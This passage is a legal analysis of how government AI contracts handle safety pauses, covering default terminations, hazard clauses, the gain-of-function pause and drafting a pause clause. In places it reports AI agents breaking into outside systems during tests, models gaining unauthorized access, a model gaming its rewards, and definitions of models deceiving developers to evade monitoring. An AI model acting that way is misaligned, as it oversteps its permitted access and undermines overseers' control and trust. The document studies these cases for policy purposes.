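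The share of work completed is harder to measure. A developer that has used half its planned computing might call the model half finished, but the agency could reasonably disagree if the model cannot pass a required safety test. The developer has a stronger case if the contract makes the evaluation part of the work, because staff who spend six weeks testing the model are then making progress even though training has stopped. But the agency could also use the test as a milestone. In *Powertronic Systems Florida, Inc*, a case Clarke describes, the Navy terminated a contract for pressure switches because the company had not made enough progress on testing its first article, an early unit that a manufacturer submits for approval.

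A suspended schedule does not fully protect a developer either. In *U.S. Aeroteam, Inc.*, decided in May 2025, O'Connell upheld the default termination of a company making trailers for aircraft engines. The Air Force had suspended Aeroteam's delivery dates "indefinitely" in March 2016 while it considered the company's request for more money. But Aeroteam had promised to make a good-faith effort to keep producing and shipping trailers. It shipped four that were already finished and then made none for two years and nine months.

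Aeroteam kept insisting on payment before resuming work. The Air Force sent two cure notices and offered to cancel the remaining trailers if the company returned about $3.7 million in progress payments. The company refused and lost the contract and the right to keep the overpayment. The board noted that the disputes clause required Aeroteam to keep working while it pursued its claims.

An AI developer should read carefully any agreement that suspends its schedule for safety reasons, and continue any tests the agreement requires. It should also avoid making restarting work conditional on payment for the idle weeks, even if it believes the government owes the money.

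The board compared Aeroteam with *Universal Fiberglass* (1976), in which a maker of small mail trucks had no money for parts and had let its workforce "wither away". A developer that keeps its engineers, reserves computing capacity for the restart and gives the agency a dated test plan would look very different from that truck maker. It would still need a credible finish date, because these preparations would not recover the missing 13 weeks.

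The developer should support that date with a critical-path analysis, which identifies the tasks whose delay moves the completion date. SmallGovCon's *Termination For Default* describes a Department of Veterans Affairs contractor that could not show how the events it complained about had affected its critical path, and lost its appeal.

If parts of a contract are separate, a default on one may not justify terminating the others. In *Nelson* (2015), the Army Corps of Engineers hired a company to build stone dikes at four sites on the Mississippi River, each with its own price and schedule. The company was late at two sites, but the government terminated the work at all four. According to Florida Construction Legal Updates, the Armed Services Board held that the government could not terminate the work at the other two sites because of those delays. An AI contract might similarly price and schedule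 the hosting of an existing model separately from the training of a new one. A pause in training would then be a poor reason to terminate the hosting.

### When the agency waits too long

An agency that lets a late contractor keep working may lose its right to terminate for the missed date. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), the government waited 48 days after a missed delivery before terminating, while the contractor continued to work. The Court of Claims held that the government had given up the delivery date. The contractor had to show that the government had failed to terminate within a reasonable time, in circumstances that suggested it was tolerating the delay, and that the contractor had relied on this by continuing to work with the government's knowledge and consent.

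In the AI example, suppose that by 17 November, 48 days after the 30 September deadline, the contracting officer has sent no warning, agency engineers have commented on new test results, and the developer has spent another $5 million. If the contracting officer then terminates for the missed deadline, the developer has a good *DeVito* argument. That argument would be much weaker if the contracting officer had written on 1 October that the government reserved its rights and was considering termination.

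Forty-eight days is not a fixed limit, and the government can regain its right to terminate for default by setting a reasonable new date. A developer that is still paused may struggle to prove that it relied on the government's silence, since it was not spending money on finishing the model. Evidence that it was testing the model with the agency's encouragement would help.

The waiver argument is weaker before the delivery date. Aeroteam relied on a case in which the government had let a contractor work for 10 to 13 months after the completion date. The board rejected the comparison because Aeroteam's completion date had not passed and the government had kept trying to agree on a new schedule.

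### The A-12 aircraft

The longest-running dispute over a default termination concerned the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it for a fixed price of about $4.8 billion. The aircraft became too heavy, the work fell behind schedule and the companies missed the 1990 date for the first flight. That August, the Navy set a new schedule without their agreement.

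By the end of the year, the companies had said finishing would cost far more than the contract price and had asked the Navy to restructure the deal. The Navy sent a cure notice in December, terminated the contract for default on 7 January 1991, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion in progress payments.

The companies sued, arguing that the Navy had given up the original schedule and could not hold them to the new one. They also argued that Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had made the real decision. In 1996 the Court of Federal Claims converted the termination to one for convenience because the contracting officer had not exercised independent judgment. It later awarded the companies about $1.2 billion. The Federal Circuit reversed in 1999, holding that pressure from senior officials did not invalidate a termination related to the companies' performance.

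After another trial, the lower court upheld the default, but in 2003 the Federal Circuit sent the case back again. It said the lower court had focused on the date of the first flight and needed to ask whether the companies were likely to finish the whole contract on time. The lower court applied that broader test and upheld the default in 2007, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2009. An agency that terminates an AI contract for default over one missed training checkpoint could face the same objection, because the developer might still deliver the model on time.

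The companies also argued in their defense that the government knew a great deal about stealth technology from earlier secret aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117A, and had wrongly failed to share it. To decide whether this was true, the courts would have had to examine some of the country's most sensitive military technology. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and the lower court stopped considering the defense.

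In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not win while secrecy kept the companies from presenting a plausible defense. The companies could not win by default either. The Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, so the companies could keep the $1.35 billion for the time being, and the government did not have to pay them the $1.2 billion they wanted.

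The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the government had any duty to share such secrets. The parties settled in January 2014, 23 years after the termination, in a deal worth about $400 million to the Navy. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three EA-18G Growler aircraft, and General Dynamics gave the Navy a $198 million credit toward a destroyer.

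### Secrecy and AI on classified networks

The same problem could arise when a company develops AI for a classified network. A developer might argue that the government knew a training method was dangerous and said nothing, but the only proof might be secret test results.

If the 2011 ruling applied, the agency could not use the privilege to block that defense and then recover money for the default. In the running example, the developer has spent $18 million by 2 June and received $10 million. If a court left both sides where they stood, the developer would keep the $10 million and would not have to pay for a replacement, but it would not recover the other $8 million even if its defense was entirely true.

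A developer should be careful about relying on this result. The government can sometimes collect a contract debt by withholding money it owes the developer on other work. If it has already done this when the lawsuit starts, leaving the parties where they are could favor the government. The developer should therefore get legal advice before letting a large debt be offset.

The ruling is also narrow. It concerned a defense that the government had withheld superior knowledge, and the Court limited it to cases in which both sides have enough evidence for a trial but a court cannot reach a reliable judgment without the secret evidence. Cleared judges and lawyers can often examine classified evidence in a closed proceeding, so it does not always create that problem. The government must also invoke the privilege formally, and it may decide not to. A developer that only needs to prove the date of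 a test or the length of the pause may be able to use an unclassified record.

### The $32 million difference

On 2 June 2027, the contracting officer terminates the contract for default. The developer has received $10 million in progress payments and has spent $18 million, including about $4 million in standing costs during the pause. The agency then pays another company $52 million for the same model, $12 million more than the original price.

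| | The default stands | The termination becomes one for convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for costs to date | $0 | $18.0 million |
| Profit on those costs, at 10 percent | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Settlement costs | $0 | $0.2 million |
| Progress payments already received | –$10.0 million | –$10.0 million |
| Excess reprocurement costs | –$12.0 million | $0 |
| **Balance for the developer** | **Owes $22.0 million** | **Receives $10.0 million** |

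If the termination for default is upheld, the developer repays the $10 million it received and pays $12 million toward the replacement. Counting its own spending, it loses $30 million on a $40 million contract. If the developer proves that the delay was excusable, the default clause treats the termination as one for convenience. The developer then keeps the $10 million and receives another $10 million, which leaves it $32 million better off than under a default.

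Converting a default termination into a termination for convenience can leave a developer better off than if the contract had continued. An excusable delay normally gives the developer more time but no money for the idle weeks. In a convenience settlement, the developer can recover the costs of those weeks if they are allowable. The calculation assumes that all $18 million is allowable, which the government might dispute.

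The profit is also uncertain. If the developer had expected to make $4 million on the whole contract, the $4 million it spent on the pause would have erased that profit. The official settling the termination can take this into account and might allow much less than 10 percent. With no profit, the difference would still be $30.2 million.

If the contract was heading for a loss, the government would reduce the settlement further. Suppose the whole project would have cost $44 million. Under the formula in the FAR Council proposal, the official would allow no profit and multiply the $18 million by 40/44, which gives about $16.4 million. The developer would receive about $6.6 million instead of $10 million.

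Whether the agency can recover the $12 million in excess costs depends on the replacement it buys. The Federal Circuit held in *Cascade Pacific International v. United States* (1985) that to recover such costs, the government must show that it bought something similar, paid more for it and acted reasonably to limit the extra cost. An agency that orders a more capable model a year later may struggle to prove that the default caused the whole difference. If the new contract also allows three more months for safety tests, the original developer could argue that the agency changed the job. If the agency buys no replacement, it has no excess reprocurement costs to recover, though it may seek other damages.

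A government claim for money, like a contractor's, normally needs a contracting officer's decision before a board can consider it. In *1-A Construction & Fire, LLP*, the CBCA upheld the default termination of a contractor upgrading water systems in a national forest, but dismissed the government's request for excess reprocurement costs for lack of jurisdiction.

The table leaves out interest, legal fees and any damages the contract sets for each day of delay. It also assumes that the agency takes none of the unfinished work. Under 52.249-8, the government can demand partly completed supplies, plans and information that the contractor produced specifically for the terminated work. It must pay an agreed amount for them, which would reduce the contractor's loss. No tribunal seems to have decided whether this covers the weights of a half-trained model. If it does, a developer that stopped because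 it thought the model was dangerous could have to hand it over to the agency, which might give it to the replacement company.

A conversion also does not automatically get the developer paid, because the developer still has to submit its costs. The proposed 90-day deadline for settlement proposals would run from the termination date, and a board could take years to convert a default. If the rule becomes final, a developer that is appealing should request an extension or submit a provisional proposal within the original period, rather than assume that the deadline runs from the date it wins.

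### Cost-reimbursement contracts

The same default costs the developer much less under a cost-reimbursement contract. The termination clause, 52.249-6, requires the government to give ten days' notice before terminating for default. The developer still recovers its allowable costs, except the cost of preparing its settlement proposal, and does not owe excess reprocurement costs.

If all $18 million in costs is allowable, the government in the example would owe the developer another $8 million. It would also reduce the fee. Under 52.249-6, the fee after a default is based on the share of the work the government has accepted, so a developer that has delivered nothing might get no fee. Even so, the difference between termination for default and for convenience would be a few million dollars at most, not $32 million. A failed safety excuse is therefore far more expensive under the fixed-price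 contracts that the federal government prefers.

### The effect on future contracts

The contracting officer must report a default termination, and any later withdrawal or conversion of it, to the government's performance records. Other contracting officers check these records when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. For many larger contracts, the codified FAR also requires bidders to disclose whether an agency has terminated any of their contracts for default in the past three years.

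A default does not automatically exclude a developer from future contracts. The developer can explain that it stopped work after a dangerous test result, which may reassure an agency that cares about safety but make another worry that the company will stop again. The developer should have a short, accurate explanation ready that does not reveal classified or dangerous details.

A serious case could lead to debarment, which bars a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The codified grounds include a willful failure to perform that is serious enough to justify debarment. A deliberate safety pause could meet that description, but debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. A developer that reported the danger promptly and offered a restart plan would therefore have a good argument against it.

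The developer may also be able to challenge its performance rating. *O-Tech Solutions, LLC* (Arnett, 2023) describes a contractor that contested both its termination for cause and its performance assessment in the same appeal, which concerned a fiber-optic system at an Air Force base. An AI developer should make a separate claim about the rating, because overturning the termination might not correct every statement in the assessment.

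Clearing the record could take years. The Air Force terminated Aeroteam's contract in December 2018, and the board did not rule until May 2025. A developer that wins after a similar wait might recover its $10 million but could have lost several larger contracts in the meantime.

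## Safety stops in other public contracts

The standard clauses on delay and default treat danger as one of many possible causes of late delivery. Agencies that buy explosives, own nuclear laboratories or launch rockets add clauses for dangerous work. Under most of these, a contractor whose own safety failure leads to a stop must bear the cost of the idle time and still meet the original delivery date.

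### Four clauses for hazardous work

Under all four of the main US clauses, the contracting officer decides whether to stop the work. The grounds and the financial consequences differ.

| Clause | Ground for a stop | More money for the contractor? | More time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories (970.5223-1) | An unresolved safety violation, or substantial harm or imminent danger that the contractor caused | No extra fee or damages; the clause does not mention costs | No |
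| Construction (52.236-13) | A violation or serious danger that the contractor fails to correct promptly | No | No |
| Military explosives (252.223-7002) | A violation that the contractor fails to correct, normally within 30 days | Only if it had in fact complied | Only if it had in fact complied |
| NASA work at federal sites (1852.226-71) | A violation that the contractor fails to correct promptly | Possibly, under the ordinary stop-work clause | Possibly, under the ordinary stop-work clause |

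The Department of Energy (DOE) owns national laboratories that companies and universities run for it. Under DOE's contract clause *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), the operator must assess the hazards before work begins and agree with DOE on the conditions for starting, which then bind the operator. A stop order under the clause has no time limit, and the contracting officer decides when work may resume.

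These operating contracts generally reimburse costs, which softens the bar on extra time and fee. DOE may well keep paying the laboratory's staff during a stop if their salaries are allowable costs. A fixed-price subcontractor lacks this protection. The operator must put a similar clause into subcontracts for complex or hazardous work on site, so a small company could lose ten weeks' income while the laboratory that hired it loses very little.

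Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order* shows that a laboratory contract can also contain the more generous ordinary stop-work clause, so the operator should check which clause an order cites.

The national laboratories also train AI models, and it is uncertain whether DOE could use the safety clause to halt a training run. The clause defines safety as including the environment and health, and it covers danger to the public as well as employees, so a model that could help someone make a weapon might qualify as a danger. But unless the contractor has already caused substantial harm or left a violation unresolved, the danger must be imminent, and imminence would be hard to show for a half-trained model on an isolated computer.

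The construction clause could affect a company that builds a data center for an agency. According to FAR's *Accident prevention*, contracting officers must include the clause in fixed-price construction contracts above a set value. Under the clause, FAR's *Accident Prevention* (1991), the officer first tells the builder about the danger, in person or by phone, and confirms it in writing. The officer may stop the work only if the builder then fails or refuses to act promptly. If a builder ignores a warning about an unstable crane and the officer closes the site for two weeks, the builder gets no extra time to finish the job.

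The clause's wording could produce an unfair result because it lets the officer demand correction of "any condition" that seriously endangers the public or government staff, whoever created it. A builder that refuses to fix a hazard left by another company could face an unpaid stop, and would probably have to argue that the order was not proper under this clause.

*Safety Precautions for Ammunition and Explosives* (2023), from the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR (DFARS), is fairer to a contractor that has done nothing wrong. The contractor can get an adjustment to the price and schedule if the contracting officer later finds that it had complied with the safety manual and the contract's safety terms. DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026) kept this text in effect from 1 February 2026 and applies it to research, development and testing as well as manufacturing.

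The same deviation makes the safety rules hard to drop when a project is running late. A contracting officer needs approval from both the explosives safety staff and the head of the contracting office to waive the manual's mandatory requirements before award. An AI developer would encounter this clause only if its project involved explosives, for instance in live tests of a guidance system, and the clause would cover the explosives, not the model.

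NASA's *Revision to Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 26* (2026) shows that the agency relies on the contract's ordinary stop-work clause. A contractor that fails to correct a violation could therefore ask for more time and money, though NASA would presumably answer that the contractor had caused its own loss. NASA can also require the contractor to replace staff and record the failure in the contractor's performance history.

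A second NASA clause, 1852.226-73, applies to nearly all NASA contracts worth $500,000 or more, wherever the contractor does the work. It lets NASA terminate a contract for a "major breach" of safety or security. Major safety breaches include those that cause a death, a mission failure or at least $1 million in damage. Major security breaches include those that compromise classified information or computer services. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and shut down a network, NASA might call that a major breach of security by the agent's developer.

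NASA's *Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 23* (2025) made the old numbers for these clauses obsolete on 19 December 2025, and the replacements followed on 20 February 2026. In older contracts, the major-breach clause is 1852.223-75, *Major breach of safety or security* (2002). A contract signed between the two dates might contain neither version.

### Why the contractor goes unpaid

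Stops are left unpaid because a contractor that ignores a safety rule has usually saved money by doing so, and the public should not also pay it to stand idle while it fixes the problem. The threat of an unpaid stop also gives the contracting officer a way to put pressure on a careless company without terminating the contract.

In the $40 million example, an ordinary ten-week stop-work order raised the price to $43.3 million and moved the delivery date to 9 December. Under a term like the construction clause, the price would stay at $40 million and the model would still be due on 30 September, so the developer would forgo the $3.3 million increase and could also face a default termination.

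That gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. A manager who sees an alarming test result might call it preliminary, repeat the test with easier settings, or postpone the next one until after delivery. Hiding a hazard would be easier than on a building site, where an inspector can see a missing guardrail, because the government may know about a model's dangerous abilities only from the developer's own tests. It is hard to know how often contractors hide hazards under the existing clauses, since successful concealment leaves no record.

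The clauses partly offset this. Under the construction and explosives clauses, a contractor that fixes a problem promptly should avoid a stop, so it pays for little beyond the repair. That protection helps less with AI, because a developer may need weeks to find out why a model has acquired an ability. NASA requires contractors at federal sites to report accidents and close calls immediately, so a company that hides one breaks its contract.

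But NASA has also given contractors a reason to dispute how bad an accident was. NASA's interim rule *Risk Management* (2000) denied a contractor its award fee, an extra payment for good performance, for any evaluation period in which a major breach occurred. Under a rule like that, a contractor with $1.05 million in damage would have a strong reason to seek a lower repair estimate.

### Workers who stop the job

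DOE has long used its contracts to protect workers, according to its *Worker Safety and Health Program*. A separate regulation, 10 CFR part 851, gives workers the right to stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards. They must act responsibly and follow the site's approved procedures. Workers may also decline a task that seems to pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to them, if there is too little time to use the normal reporting process. Employers may not punish workers for using these rights.

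A stop-work rule that suits a leaking valve is much less suited to an AI model, because a dangerous model may threaten people outside the laboratory months later without exposing anyone inside it to harm. The Department of Energy's rules on reprisals, in 10 CFR part 708, come closer to covering that risk. They protect a contractor's employee who refuses to take part in an activity because of a reasonable fear of serious injury to the public. The employee must normally have asked the employer to remove the danger first, and must report the matter soon after refusing.

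Neither rule changes the delivery date. If three engineers lawfully refuse to continue a training run, the laboratory may not punish them, but it must still show that any delay is excusable under the usual Federal Acquisition Regulation test. The contract for the Fermilab physics laboratory includes that test.

Most AI developers do not work at DOE sites, and their employees have no comparable federal right to halt a project. However, under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor or subcontractor may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A similar statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

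Both protect a report that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A repeatable test in which the model gave working instructions for a nerve agent would probably be specific enough, but a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly probably would not.

The employee must also report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the GAO, a federal official who oversees the contract, or a manager at the company whose job includes dealing with misconduct. Journalists are not on the list, and neither statute gives employees a right to reveal classified information. An employee who suffers reprisals has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The agency can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay, and an employee who gets no relief within 210 days may sue in federal court. An employment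 contract or confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights.

The statutes have two gaps that matter for AI. They exclude much work for the intelligence agencies, where separate and weaker protections apply. They also refer to contracts and grants, so it is less certain that they cover an employee working under an "other transaction" agreement.

A protected report can change the company's legal position, though it does not stop the work. If an engineer tells the contracting officer about a test result that management left out of its letters, the agency will doubt the rest of the company's claim for extra time. But an agency that receives such a report and does nothing for two months will find it harder to argue later that the developer's pause came as a surprise.

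### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest precedent for stopping research out of fear of its results comes from virology. In some gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House announced that agencies would release no new money for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Routine testing of natural strains could continue unless it was likely to make them more dangerous.

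The White House asked researchers whose projects were already funded to pause voluntarily, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to the scientists it thought were affected. If NIH funded a project through a grant, it could withhold the next installment, and the scientist could often continue the parts that raised no concern. If it funded the project through a research contract, it could order the work to stop, and it appears to have issued stop-work orders for some influenza projects.

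The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. An agency head could grant an exemption if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments, and they argued that stopping this work made the public less safe.

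The pause lasted a little over three years, until 19 December 2017. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and took advice from an expert board on biosecurity. The Department of Health and Human Services then replaced the blanket halt with a review of individual proposals, in which a panel would examine research expected to create an enhanced pandemic virus before the department decided whether to fund it.

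President Trump ordered a second halt on 5 May 2025. Executive Order 14292 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also required agencies to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy, due within 120 days, was ready. The White House missed that deadline. Over the summer, NIH told researchers on dozens of projects to suspend work, including some tuberculosis researchers who did not think the definition covered their work.

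The 2025 order told agencies to suspend research under the terms of each contract or grant, so who paid for the idle time depended on those terms. A similar order on AI would probably cost a developer with a fixed-price contract much more than one with a cost-reimbursement contract. If the government instead asked for a voluntary pause, as it did for existing projects in 2014, a developer that agreed might be neither paid for the idle time nor excused for the delay.

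The first pause is also a warning because it lasted far longer than the 90 days of an ordinary stop-work order. If the developer in the $40 million example stopped on 1 March 2027 for as long as the virologists did, it could not restart until May 2030. At $300,000 a week, its standing costs would come to almost $50 million, more than the whole contract price. An agency facing a pause that long would almost certainly terminate for convenience, and the developer should plan for that from the first month.

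The comparison with AI contracts has limits. Most of the virologists had grants, with no product to deliver and no replacement supplier to pay for, so the pause did not produce the disputes over default that an AI contract could. The government also knew roughly which experiments worried it before they began, whereas an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training the model.

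### Terms in other countries

None of the main British, European, Australian or Canadian contract terms appears to give a supplier an express right to pause AI development because it thinks the work is unsafe.

| Terms | Can the delivery date move? | Who pays for the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Model Services Contract | Yes, if the customer's breach caused the delay | The customer, for delay it caused |
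| EU model clauses for buying AI | The main contract decides | The main contract decides |
| Australia's AI model clauses | The main contract decides | The main contract decides |
| Canada's general conditions | Yes, for a suspension by the government or an excusable delay | The government for a suspension, unless the supplier defaults; normally the supplier for an excusable delay |

The British government publishes its Model Services Contract for large and complex services, generally those worth more than £20 million. A supplier gets more time and can claim compensation if it can show that it would have met a milestone but for an "Authority Cause", which broadly means a material breach by the government customer. The milestone moves by the length of the delay the customer caused. If the customer supplies test data six weeks late and this delays the work by six weeks, the milestone should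 move by six weeks. A dangerous test result would not qualify, because it is not a breach by the customer.

The more useful British contract term for a safety pause is the one on rectification plans. When a supplier is likely to miss a milestone, it must tell the customer and may have to propose a plan to correct the problem. A developer could offer a plan with four weeks of testing, a decision on a fixed date and a revised date for the model. If the customer accepts, it will find it harder to terminate while the developer keeps to the plan. Acceptance does not necessarily cancel the payments due for lateness, so the developer should ask the customer to cancel them in writing. The customer can reject an inadequate plan, and failure to produce an acceptable one can lead to termination.

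The British force majeure clause would not help much either. It covers events outside a party's reasonable control, but not those that result from the party's own failure to take reasonable precautions. A customer could argue, much as a US agency would, that the developer built the model and should have tested it earlier.

In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated set of European contract clauses specifically for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Public bodies can choose whether to use them. Under the high-risk version, if a supplier has reason to think its system does not meet the clauses, it must immediately take the necessary corrective action and tell the customer. The supplier must also manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.

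A developer that stops to fix such a risk can therefore argue that it is doing what the contract requires, which is a better argument than most American developers have. But the clauses are attached to a main contract and deliberately leave out payment, delivery dates and liability, so the developer could have to correct the system and still owe damages for delivering it late. The EU's AI Act also imposes a duty to correct high-risk systems, which can extend to withdrawing or disabling them. That duty applies once a system is on the market or in use, so it does not cover a model still in training.

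Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers two groups of optional clauses, one for sellers that use AI while providing a service and one for agencies that buy or commission an AI system. The clauses cover matters such as disclosure, human oversight, testing and incident reporting. An agency could use them to find out about a dangerous model sooner. They form part of a larger contract, and a seller that wants extra time has to look for it in the rest of that contract.

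Canada has the most complete rules on stopping work. PSPC's *Stop Work Order*, a form from the federal purchasing department, requires the supplier to stop all work at once, including that of its subcontractors, and to "incur no further expense". A developer with a computing reservation it cannot cancel would have trouble following that literally. But under the general conditions behind the form, the government can suspend work for up to 180 days, and the supplier recovers its added costs plus a fair profit unless it defaults or abandons the contract. The delivery date moves by the length of the suspension, plus any time the government considers necessary for restarting.

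In the running example, a Canadian suspension that began on 1 March 2027 could last until 28 August, compared with 30 May under the American clause. The developer would have to keep its team ready for twice as long, but the government would pay for it.

A Canadian supplier that stops on its own decision is in a much weaker position. The general conditions of its contract excuse a delay only if the cause was beyond the supplier's reasonable control, was not its fault, and was something it could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. The supplier must report the delay as soon as it learns of it, and has 15 working days to explain the circumstances and propose a way to work around them. The government may terminate the contract after 30 days of excusable delay, which is less than halfway through a ten-week safety pause.

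PSPC is archiving the manual that contains these Canadian terms and moving it to another website. A supplier should use the version and date cited in its contract, because the online copy may have changed since the supplier signed.

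## Drafting a safety-pause clause for an AI contract

No standard clause gives a developer the right to stop for safety, and the hazard clauses mostly leave a stopped contractor unpaid. Parties who want better terms have to write their own clause, preferably before they sign the contract. After a test has gone wrong, each side knows which wording would suit it, and the developer has little to offer in exchange for more time.

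### Existing proposals

Drafters have few precedents to copy. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. None specifies who may authorize a restart, or on what evidence. Perez proposes legislation that would let an agency order companies to interrupt dangerous AI activity. Each order would give reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and name the conditions for resuming and the person who certifies that they have been met. No legislature has adopted the proposal, and it concerns systems already in operation, but its requirements for an order are a good checklist for a contract clause.

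The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

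The closest thing to a procurement clause is in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), which proposes terms for city contracts covering AI systems that score streets or generate images for urban planning. The contract would list triggers for pausing the system and for returning to an earlier version, such as use beyond the approved purpose or a cluster of complaints. A standing panel that includes residents could recommend a pause. Mushkani developed the proposal from research with community groups in Montréal. No city appears to have adopted the clauses, and they do not settle who pays the vendor during a pause.

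General advice on AI contracts tends to omit safety pauses. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends terms on incident notices, model updates and termination, but not on pausing. GSA's AI clause lets only the government suspend use. No published federal contract appears to give a developer the right to pause training, paid or unpaid.

### The trigger

A drafter has four main options, and a contract can combine them.

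| Trigger | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| A named evaluation threshold | Both sides know it in advance, and an outsider can repeat the test | It misses dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| A serious incident | A real event is hard to invent | The harm may come first |
| A regulator's request | It comes from outside the developer | It may come late, or without reasons |
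| The developer's good-faith judgement | It covers surprises | It is easy to abuse and hard to disprove |

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the level it sets. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. A contract that protected only pauses after a confirmed crossing would have left a developer in that position unprotected for the first 25 days.

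The trigger should cover inconclusive results. But a company can almost always say it cannot rule something out, so the clause should also require a particular test score or a written assessment by a named expert.

A test that the parties choose at signing could be useless a year later, so they need a quick procedure for replacing it. For example, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contaminated the result, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws.

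The parties could borrow the definition of an incident from California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Both cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but they exclude behavior in a test designed to elicit it. A developer relying on this definition alone could not pause after a bad result in such a test, which is probably when it would most want to.

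A safety-pause clause should cover government requests as well as legal orders. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The same month, OpenAI delayed a release because the government asked it to, and a clause limited to legal orders would not cover that kind of delay. The contract should list the agencies whose requests can trigger a pause and require those requests to be in writing.

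Perez criticizes rules that let the regulated company judge whether it has crossed the line, and a good-faith trigger has the same weakness. Omitting the trigger would be worse, because the most alarming result may be one that nobody expected. A reasonable compromise is to let a good-faith concern justify a one-week pause, which is long enough to repeat a test and bring in an outsider.

### Who calls the pause and who confirms it

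Whoever calls the pause must be able to act quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company handles the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A contract can follow the same order by having a named safety officer at the developer stop the work first and explain afterwards. Requiring approval from the developer's board would prevent some rash pauses, but it could take days.

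Confirmation can be slower, and no one is ideally placed to do it. The contracting officer may not understand the test and works for an agency that wants its model. An outside evaluator understands the test but cannot bind the government. A joint panel could combine the two, though it might split evenly.

The clause could divide the decision between the evaluator and the contracting officer. The evaluator would report on whether the result is real and whether further training could make the danger worse. The officer would then decide on time and money, and would have to give written reasons for rejecting the evaluator's view. The contract should also specify what happens if the officer does not answer. Postponing the delivery date without releasing any payment would protect the developer from default and still give it a reason to press for a decision.

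The evaluator should be able to rerun the test, because the developer usually knows the most about its model and has its own interests. A company normally wants to keep its system running, but one that is late on a fixed-price contract may want it paused.

The developer can again split its notice between a short letter to the contracting officer and a technical report for cleared staff. Mushkani's template for a pause memo is a useful starting point for the letter. It covers the type of trigger, the evidence with version numbers, the immediate steps, the plan for returning to an earlier version, and what the team must redo before restarting.

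### Which work stops

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. During a test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer but continued with smaller ones. It reviewed each task before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the more secure systems first. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

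A clause that says only "training stops" would fit these events badly. The clause also should not assume that safety tests can always continue, because a test can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

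The contract could instead include a list that sorts the work by risk. In the $40 million example, the main training run would stop at once, hacking tests would continue only on an isolated network, and engineers would keep working on the user interface, which would also reduce the bill for idle staff.

The parties should decide how to treat a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version of the model. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back one model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards. If a developer has to go back three weeks, a ten-week pause delays the work by 13 weeks. The clause should count the extra three weeks if the evaluator agrees that the rollback was necessary.

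### Time limits and restarting

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down means giving labs enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Her argument favors a clause that lets work restart when the developer meets a set condition rather than on a set date. But an agency cannot plan around a pause with no end date, and a developer with unlimited time has less reason to meet the condition quickly.

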